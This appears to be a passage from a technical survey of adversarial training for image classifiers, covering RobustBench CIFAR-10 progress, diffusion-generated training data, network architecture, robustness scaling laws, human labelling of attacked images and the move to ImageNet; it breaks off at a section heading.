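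Averages over a few runs can also hide a collapse. ELLE, a relative of GradAlign that needs less computation, averages 32.46% in the benchmark with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. If a method collapses in half its runs, a researcher has a one-in-two chance of missing the problem after training one network and a one-in-eight chance after training three.

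Results are least dependable near the radius where a method begins to fail. For random-start FGSM at 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari report 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another, with the same type of network. The two figures cannot come from the same trained weights. ImageNet results at 6/255 also conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. In the figures that Mehouachi and Jabari reproduce from the N-FGSM paper, however, plain FGSM has 0.08% robust accuracy and random-start FGSM has 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had too little compute to repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain the disagreement.

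## Where did the rise in the CIFAR-10 score come from?

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, and the leading model, from 2024, has 73.71%. The two models differ in loss function, training length, network size and number of training images, so their scores alone don't explain the rise. But many groups used the same few wide residual networks, and the RobustBench table allows comparisons in which the network stays the same:

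| Network | Added training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None (Mądry) | 2018 | 44.04% |
| WRN-34-10 | None (TRADES) | 2019 | 53.08% |
| WRN-34-10 | None (weight perturbation) | 2020 | 56.17% |
| WRN-34-10 | None | 2022 | 58.04% |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| WRN-70-16 | Real photographs | 2020 | 65.87% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.10% |
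| WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 2023 | 70.69% |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real photographs | 2019 | 59.53% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 2023 | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 2024 | 67.73% |

The score rose 29.7 points in total. Judging by the WRN-70-16 rows, 13.1 points came from better training and a larger network, and another 13.6 came from adding images and training longer, which the extra images make worthwhile. The last 3.0 points came from even larger networks and more synthetic images.

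### Better training on the same 50,000 images

WRN-34-10 gained 14.0 points in four years without added images. More than half of that gain required no new method, since Pang and colleagues had reached 52.2% on this network with plain PGD training by stopping early and using a higher weight decay. Progress then slowed, and two WRN-34-10 entries from 2024 scored 57.09% and 57.30%, below the best result from 2022.

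Some of the small differences between rows come from the attack radius. RobustBench notes that TRADES and several other entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, accuracy fell by roughly four points for each additional 1/255 between 6/255 and 8/255, so the smaller radius probably raises accuracy by about 0.4 points. That is small compared with the 14-point rise, but it can change the order of neighbouring entries. For example, a 2021 model tested at 0.031 scores 59.64% and ranks just above the 2019 WRN-28-10, which scores 59.53%.

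*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, from DeepMind, describes the experiments behind the two WRN-70-16 results from 2020. The baseline was a WRN-28-10 with plain PGD training and early stopping, which averaged 50.80% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The table shows how much single changes to this baseline added:

| Change | Gain in points |
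|---|---|
| WRN-46-20, with about seven times as many parameters | 2.4 |
| Averaging the weights during training | 1.5 |
| TRADES loss | 1.1 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 0.9 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 0.6 |

These gains add up to 6.5 points. A WRN-70-16 with all the other changes, which is about as large as a WRN-46-20, scored 6.3 points above the baseline. The 2020 record therefore came from several modest improvements, most of them already known from ordinary training.

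The activation function is easy to overlook because the leaderboard usually gives only a network's depth and width. ReLU, the usual choice, replaces negative values with zero, while SiLU, a smooth function, multiplies each value x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Replacing ReLU with SiLU added 1.1 points when training included extra photographs. The WRN-70-16 rows all use SiLU, so it doesn't affect comparisons among them. The 2019 WRN-28-10 used ReLU and the 2023 one used SiLU, so about one point of the difference between those two may come from the activation function rather than the data.

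### Adding photographs without labels

Schmidt and colleagues had proved that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that the additional examples don't need labels. A robust network gives the same answer throughout the ball around an image, and researchers can train a network to do this without knowing the correct answer.

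They used Schmidt's artificial task, with class centres θ* and −θ*. A classifier learned from a few labelled examples guesses labels for m unlabelled ones. The learner then multiplies each unlabelled example xᵢ by its guessed label ỹᵢ and averages the results:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde y_i x_i=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta^*+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde y_i z_i$$

Here yᵢ is the true label and zᵢ is the noise in example i. If two thirds of the guesses are right, the bracket equals 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The wrong guesses weaken the signal but don't change its direction, which is all that matters for a linear classifier. When the examples have many dimensions, the noise term becomes small compared with the signal as m grows. Carmon and colleagues proved that in this setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also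 enough for high robust accuracy. If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the task, the learner needs about four times as many in total.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to select the images and predict their labels, known as pseudo-labels. They then trained a WRN-28-10 on the combined set with the TRADES loss. Under their strongest attack, its robust accuracy was 7.1 points higher than that of the original TRADES network, and it later ranked first in Croce and Hein's first AutoAttack ranking. When they used the same images for ordinary training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

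Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, to measure separately how much extra images and their labels improve robust accuracy. SVHN has a main training set of 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 labelled images. Training on both sets, with pseudo-labels replacing the true labels on the extra images, raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the main set alone. Using the true labels instead added at most one more point.

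The choice of images also affected the score. *Uncovering the Limits* reports 58.41% with Carmon's selection from Tiny Images and 59.12% with 500,000 images selected by a different classifier. Expanding the new selection to a million images lowered the score to 58.89%, probably because the additional images were less like those in CIFAR-10.

### How can a model trained only on CIFAR-10 supply new images?

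The owners of Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used synthetic images instead. Their best source was a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many steps. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images labelled the synthetic ones, and they then trained a robust network on both sets.

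The diffusion model has no outside information about cats or trucks. It can still help because adversarial training makes poor use of the original images, which the network eventually memorises. A good generator produces plausible variations and combinations of those images, giving the network many more examples for adversarial training than it can memorise. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes this as helping to "densify the image manifold", or fill the gaps between the training images.

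Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images alone would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of unlimited capacity, the classifier that supplies the labels must be accurate on realistic images, the generator must not produce images that are adversarial for that classifier, and it must have some chance of producing any realistic image. These conditions allow the generator to produce unrealistic images too. If the network's capacity is limited, fitting unrealistic images leaves less capacity for realistic ones, so the generator must also produce images in about the same proportions as in the real data.

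These conditions explain why even extremely blurry generated images can improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million images from it. Training a WRN-28-10 on a mix of these and real images raised its robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%.

To compare several generators, they then took 10,000 images from each and looked for each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

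| Source of added images | Nearest neighbour is a training image | Nearest neighbour is a test image | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.1% | 0.2% | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 2.6 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 29.3% | 29.2% | 3.2 | 60.73% |

The diffusion model's images were as close to unseen test images as to the training images, so it was not just copying its training data. By contrast, 90% of mixup's blended images were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image, which may be why mixup had done so little for robustness. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but was less useful for training, so a better FID does not guarantee that a generator will help more.

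A network trained only on BigGAN images had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but 43% on real test images. BigGAN's images were apparently too uniform for the network to learn much from them. A network trained only on the diffusion model's images reached 58.43% on the real test set, compared with 54.44% for a network trained on the original images. Accurate labels were again less important than suitable images. A WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% even when the classifier that labelled the images was only 74% accurate.

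Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model, EDM. It generates images for a chosen class, so no separate classifier has to guess their labels. With a million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the older model's images. Better images from the same diffusion model also made the network more robust. Cutting EDM's cleaning steps from 20 to 5 raised FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy to about 58%, which was still higher than without any added images.

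Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier on Wang's synthetic images and also makes its internal features resemble those of the diffusion model that generated the images. It reports further improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### More images or longer training?

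The WRN-70-16 with 57.14% trained for 200 epochs, and the one with 70.69% for 2,000. An epoch here means 50,000 images, whatever the mix of real and synthetic, so the later network trained on ten times as many images in total, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects on a WRN-28-10 by changing the training length with and without synthetic images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

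| Added images | Epochs | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million synthetic | 400 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million synthetic | 800 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million synthetic | 1,600 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 20 million synthetic | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

At 400 epochs, the synthetic images added 9.1 points. Training six times as long added another 3.6 points with the synthetic images, but made the network slightly worse without them. Longer training had not helped with the 500,000 real photographs either. In *Uncovering the Limits*, a network trained with them scored 58.41% after 400 epochs and 56.98% after 800.

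Most of the benefit came from the first 500,000 synthetic images. In 400-epoch runs, accuracy rose from 54.37% with no synthetic images to 62.76% with 500,000, 63.35% with a million and 64.53% with 50 million. Larger sets probably matter more for bigger networks and longer runs. Raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 also added 1.6 points in runs with 5 million synthetic images.

These runs also provide evidence about what causes robust overfitting. With 50 million synthetic images, a 400-epoch run uses at most 16 million of them, so the network rarely sees one twice. Robust accuracy was 64.53% at the best checkpoint and 64.51% at the last, as expected if memorised images or wrong labels cause the overfitting. The test isn't perfect, because 20% to 30% of each batch still consisted of original images, each of which the network saw about a hundred times.

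Synthetic images also replaced other remedies for overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained with a million of them and tried five ways of altering the training images, including cutout, but none worked better than the usual random crops and flips.

### Is "no extra data" a fair label?

RobustBench lists whether each model used extra training data. A model trained on synthetic images counts as using none if the image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10. The 73.71% model is therefore listed as using no extra data, like Mądry's, although it was trained with 300 million synthetic images.

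The mark is accurate about where the information came from, since anyone with the 50,000 training images could in principle reproduce the result. The generator's own training data has to count, because a rule that treated all synthetic images as "no extra data" would allow a model to benefit from outside photographs used to train the generator. Wang tested both kinds of generator on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at lower resolution. Images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, though with a different mix of real and synthetic images.

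But the mark is misleading about how much computation a model needed. Training a diffusion model, generating millions of images and training on them for 2,000 epochs takes far more computation than most groups use for a new loss function. Many researchers therefore follow a stricter rule and leave out additional data, which *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls a "conventional fairness assumption" in adversarial training. Under that rule, the best model on the leaderboard is a WRN-34-20 from 2024, in 38th place with 58.09%. Every model in the top ten uses synthetic images.

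A reader who sorts the table by its extra-data column will compare these two groups as if they had the same resources. RobustBench does state the number of synthetic images in a note beside most such entries, but dividing the column into three categories (original images only, synthetic images, and outside photographs) would make the difference harder to miss.

### How much does the architecture matter?

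Larger networks do better when other factors are about the same. With the DeepMind group's training methods, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.14% without added images and from 60.73% to 63.58% with a million synthetic ones. Wang's best networks of the two sizes differ by 3.4 points, although the larger one also had more synthetic images. In each comparison, the larger network had about seven times as many parameters and scored roughly three points higher. Adding images raised accuracy more than increasing network size did. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images scored 58.50%, above every network on the leaderboard that used only the original images, including a WRN-70-16 that scored 57.61%.

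For the same number of parameters, a deeper network can be more robust than a wider one. *Uncovering the Limits* compares WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20, which have nearly the same number of parameters and take about as long to train. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust without extra photographs and 0.66 points more robust with them. These differences are only a little larger than the variation between runs, and in the same experiments a WRN-34-15 was slightly less robust than the narrower WRN-34-10.

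Other researchers changed how capacity is spread through the network. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang et al., 2021) argues that more parameters don't always help and that shrinking the last group of blocks can improve robustness. On RobustBench, its redesigned network, WRN-34-R, scored 61.56% with extra data and 62.54% with weight averaging as well. An ordinary WRN-34-10 with extra data and a different training method scored 62.83%, so the leaderboard doesn't show that the redesign helped more than a change in training. A later redesign, WRN-A4, scored 65.79%, almost the same as the 65.87% of the WRN-70-16 trained with real photographs.

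The clearest comparison at the top of the table is between RaWideResNet, a 2023 network built on design principles for robust convolutional networks, and Wang's ordinary WRN-70-16. With 50 million synthetic images each, the 70-16 version of RaWideResNet scored 71.07% and Wang's network scored 70.69%, a difference of 38 test images out of 10,000. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 five times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If larger networks vary as little, the gain is probably real, but it is much smaller than the gain from the synthetic images.

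Transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have done worse on CIFAR-10. With extra data, three sizes of a transformer called XCiT scored 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58%, while a ResNet-18 scored 57.67%.

### Better suited or better tuned?

Wide residual networks may lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard because they suit small photographs, or because researchers have spent years finding the right settings for them. Of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard, 74 contain some form of wide residual network, and only three are transformers. *Uncovering the Limits* found that, without extra data, the usual learning-rate schedule beat two smoother ones by more than three points, and described it as having been "tuned to Wide-ResNets". A transformer trained with settings borrowed from these networks starts at a disadvantage, and three entries from one paper are too few to show what transformers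 could do after similar effort.

Researchers keep reusing earlier training setups because they need comparable results. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested a new module on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, with training settings taken from earlier papers "to ensure a fair comparison". In a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, the module raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. The best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard trained without added images has 52.48%. Such tests can show that a module improves a particular baseline, but not that it would still help a network trained with the best known methods. That may be one reason so many reported improvements have added so little to the top score.

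Tuning probably explains a large part of the rise, though redesigned networks may also have a real advantage. Changing how a single network is trained has moved its score by 14 points, while in the best-matched comparison, a redesigned network scored 0.4 points higher than an ordinary wide residual network. A fair test would give each type of network the same synthetic images and the same amount of computation for choosing its settings.

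### Has anything passed 73.71%?

The leaderboard's top score did not change in the months after April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, still lists the WRN-94-16 first, with 73.71%. In July, Bunzel counted the same number of CIFAR-10 models, 98, none of them published after 2024.

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher score outside the leaderboard, 76.63% at the usual radius, for a network that never trains on adversarial examples. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards the states of its neighbours. It first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without this first stage, the network scored 64.98%. An ordinary ResNet given the same first stage had almost no robustness. If these figures hold, architecture can matter far more than it appears to in comparisons among residual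 networks.

The 76.63% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's scores, as the paper acknowledges. The oscillators start from random states, so the test used AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, which RobustBench excludes. The paper also reports black-box and transfer attacks as checks for gradient masking. An adaptive attack built around the oscillators would be a stronger test.

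## How high can the CIFAR-10 score go?

The network that scored 73.71% came from an attempt to predict where the score will stop rising. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained more than 230 combinations of network and dataset. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of those images. They concluded that robustness from adversarial training will level off near 90%, and that people also score about 90% on the attacked images.

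### A formula for the loss

The experiments used wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, and between 5 and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FID scores from 1.65 (the most realistic) to 35.5. Networks saw nearly every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant new images and not repeats. The main formula for the loss on the test set is

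$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\eta}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and F is the FID of those images. L is the TRADES loss, which is computed from both clean and attacked images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16.

A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third is the minimum loss that remains however large the network and the number of images get, and it is higher when the images are less realistic. For a network with 267 million parameters and 100 million images of FID 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, so the third makes up three quarters of the loss. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

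Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and the two quality exponents, ζ and η, to runs with three other generators. The formula predicted the losses for two generator settings left out of the fit. It fitted poorly for the least realistic images, so they added a second formula in which poor image quality limits the benefit of more images.

### Smaller networks, more images

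Training a network with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a network twice as large can train on only half as many images. The formula gives the best balance between network size and number of images. With realistic images, both should grow at nearly the same rate, so with four times the compute, the best choice should be roughly twice the parameters and twice the images.

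By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on more images, and it scored 71.59%. It also uses less than a third of the computation to classify an image. The network that scored 73.71% has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats.

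The WRN-82-8 result is good evidence for the formula, because its size came from the formula before anyone had trained the network. But the runs used to fit the formula covered that amount of compute, so the result is only weak evidence that the formula holds for much larger runs.

Such predictions can go out of date quickly, because a scaling law describes the training methods behind it and better methods can beat it. For an earlier scaling law, published in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew as compute to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise 60% to only 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take millions of times more. Wang and colleagues had passed 70% earlier that year using 50 million images from a better generator,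 while Debenedetti and colleagues had used at most a million from an older one. Debenedetti and colleagues' networks also fell short of published results with the same settings, reaching 59.92% in one case where the original paper reported 63.58%.

### The predicted plateau

To convert losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of their trained networks:

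$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack. Putting the floor of each formula into the line gives the accuracy that unlimited compute could reach:

| Formula | Training images | Lowest possible loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Main | FID 1.76 | 0.56 | 83.8% |
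| Second | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Second | FID 1.76 | 0.55 | 84.5% |

The 90% plateau therefore depends on an unlimited supply of new images statistically identical to CIFAR-10's. With generators about as good as those in the study, the plateau is closer to 84%.

Even with perfect images, progress towards the plateau would be extremely slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, several hundred million times the compute used for the 73.71% network. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. With the published constants, the main formula gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations, so "human performance" here means within about two points of the 90.46% they estimate for humans.

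The plateau is also partly an assumption, because both formulas include a floor on the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a third formula, a simple power law without a floor, to the lowest loss at each level of compute. At 10²⁵ operations and an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. On the straight line relating loss to accuracy, these losses correspond to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The largest run so far used about 10²¹ operations, too few to show which formula is right. The relationship between loss and accuracy may also stop being linear at losses lower than any network has reached.

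### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the plateau came from their formulas or from the test. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also labelled the attacked versions.

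On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The others no longer showed any clear object.

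| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated average) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The invalid images resemble the invariance-based examples on MNIST, but an ordinary attack designed only to fool a network produced them. Progress in robustness probably makes such images more common. An undefended network fails after changes that mean nothing to a person, while a robust network relies more on features that people use, so an attack has to alter those features. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier ImageNet experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than those on ordinary ones.

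Training attacks can cause the same problem. In one example, the ten-step attack used in training made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, but the label was still "horse". This supports Dong and colleagues' view that adversarial training teaches some wrong labels.

### How reliable is the human estimate?

The 90.46% figure probably overestimates human robustness. AutoAttack optimized its changes to fool the network and stopped as soon as the network failed. An attack optimized to fool people could probably mislead them more often within the same radius.

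The estimate also assumes that people would label all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. If they got 3% of those wrong, their average would fall to 88.2%. Some of those images may be invalid too, as happened on MNIST, but the raters could not have identified them because they saw only images that the network got wrong.

However, some of the human errors had causes other than the attack. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also got 11% to 15% of the originals wrong. That is 300 to 400 errors, compared with about 950 on the attacked versions. Perhaps a third of the errors on the attacked versions therefore came from unclear photographs or wrong labels, although Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall of about 10% to invalid attacked images.

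Three raters is also a small sample, and all three were familiar with the dataset and knew the images had been altered. The team has put some of the images in a public online quiz to collect answers from more people.

The 79.49% is biased upward because the correction removes images only from the network's failures. The correction is reasonable as a rough estimate for this one network, but the remaining 9,273 images would not be a fair test for comparing it with others, because attacks on another network would spoil different images.

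The close match between the predicted plateau and the human estimate is weak evidence that either is right, because the plateau is for networks under direct attack, while the human estimate is for people looking at images designed to fool a network.

### Why a perfect score is still possible

Bartoldson and colleagues call perfect robustness impossible, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that it is possible in principle. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. Shi and colleagues' gap of 0.42 is about twice as large, possibly because one group counted the distance as a radius. Either gap is much wider than 0.063, twice the usual perturbation radius, so balls of that radius around images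 of different classes never overlap.

A classifier can then be perfectly robust on these images by choosing the class of the nearest known example. Let d be the distance to the nearest example of a class, and 2r the smallest distance between classes. If an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to x′, then

$$d(x',\text{own class})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad d(x',\text{any other class})\ge 2r-\varepsilon$$

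The original class stays nearest as long as ε is less than r, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.106, or about 27/255.

This classifier has to know the test images in advance. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only the images in the dataset, while their theorem covers every possible image of each class. They also trained a WRN-40-10 with access to the test images, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy, so a standard network has enough capacity. Trained without the test images, the same architecture reached 43.51% under ten-step PGD, despite about 93% on its training images. They concluded that current training methods, not the data, force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

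Both findings can be true, because an image can become unrecognisable long before it comes close to an example of another class. Suppose a bird is 16/255 darker than the sky behind it. An attacker can make the bird disappear by lightening it by 8/255 and darkening the sky by 8/255. The image is still at least 0.18 away from every training photograph of another class. A classifier that had stored the original would label the altered image "bird" and be marked correct, although a person would see only sky.

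A score of 100% on the fixed test set is therefore possible in principle. But a network can't reach that score by recognising what the attacked images show, because some of them no longer show the labelled object.

### Other estimates of the limit

Another group of estimates starts from a classifier's errors on clean images. If the classifier misclassifies some region of possible images, an attacker can succeed from anywhere within ε of that region. A given rate of clean errors therefore implies a minimum loss of robustness, which depends on how closely images cluster. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that the best trained networks were far below the robustness limits calculated this way.

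Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, made the limit more realistic by requiring the errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous. They measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, a dataset of the labels that many people gave to each CIFAR-10 test image. For a network with at least 8% clean error, the limit at 8/255 fell from about 90% to about 82%. The 73.71% network has a clean error of 6.3%, so this limit does not strictly apply to it. The method also searches for the most favourable set of errors by trial, and a better search could raise the limit.

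Zhang and Sun (2024) give a lower figure in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They calculated that Bayes error limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%. Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some images could belong to more than one class. The limit falls as the perturbation radius grows, so it can be compared with an AutoAttack score only at the same radius.

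### Exponential misalignment

Invalid images could explain why scores might stop near 90%, but not why the best network still scores 73.71%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests that networks accept far too many different images as members of each class.

They studied what they call a class's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was that confident. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples vary in, mainly with the participation ratio:

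$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λ values are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 100.

| Images | Participation ratio, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 |
| Images an undefended WRN-28-10 assigns to one class | about 3,060 |
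| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. Volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so even the most robust networks confidently label a vast number of images that no person would recognise. A set this large also lies close to almost every image, which makes adversarial examples easy to find. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose.

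Most of the samples looked like noise, except those from the most robust networks in the classes with the fewest dimensions. In RaWideResNet, the deer, dog and horse classes had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and their samples showed recognisable animals.

Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in robust ImageNet networks. They also tested CLIP, which matches images with text. Its ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

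The correlation with robustness may be partly built into the method. The samples start as noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays near its maximum. The ratio therefore partly measures how far the search had to move the samples, which is itself a measure of robustness. Robust networks also tend to be less confident, at 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so the images that reach a threshold of 0.9 are more unusual for them than for an undefended network.

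None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce these dimensions. The results therefore don't show whether reducing them would make a network more robust, or whether they simply fall when a network becomes robust for other reasons.

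## Do findings on CIFAR-10 carry over to ImageNet?

Most of what researchers know about adversarial training comes from images 32 pixels wide, such as those in CIFAR-10. Larger networks and more training images raise robust accuracy on ImageNet, as they do on CIFAR-10. But a different type of network does best on ImageNet, and heavy data augmentation, which often did little on CIFAR-10, can raise robust accuracy by five percentage points. The main ImageNet experiments don't settle other questions, such as which loss function is best.

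### What changes with larger images

An ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If an attacker changes all d values by the full radius ε, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the largest possible change to an image has an L2 length of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 on ImageNet at 224×224 resolution, which is seven times as long. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, twice as large, so at the usual radii the largest change on ImageNet is 3.5 times as long as on CIFAR-10.

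The distances between photographs also grow with the number of values, so this doesn't make ImageNet 3.5 times harder. But extra pixels help the attacker. If a network shrinks a photograph by averaging each 7×7 block into one value, raising all 49 values by 4/255 raises the average by 4/255, so the attacker can copy almost any attack on the small image. A network that uses the full image is also exposed to fine patterns that averaging would remove.

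Larger images also show the network more detail. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested which effect is stronger. They trained a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, on images 224 pixels wide and tested it on other sizes with AutoAttack:

| Image width | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 53.0% | 29.5% |
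| 224 | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 320 | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Slightly larger images helped at both radii, but at 8/255 the attacker's advantage soon outweighed the extra detail.

An ℓ2 limit has the opposite problem. If it stays fixed while the image grows, the attacker has to spread the same total change over more values, so the attack gets weaker. When Singh and colleagues raised the ℓ2 limit in proportion to image width, larger images improved ℓ2 robustness only marginally.

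The number of classes matters too. In Croce and colleagues' RobustBench model table, the WRN-70-16 architecture scores 70.69% on CIFAR-10 but 42.66% on CIFAR-100, with the same image size and perturbation radius. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images in each. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine wrong classes per image, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% on ImageNet, so ImageNet scores may overestimate robustness slightly more than CIFAR-10 scores do.

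### From ResNet-50 to a billion parameters

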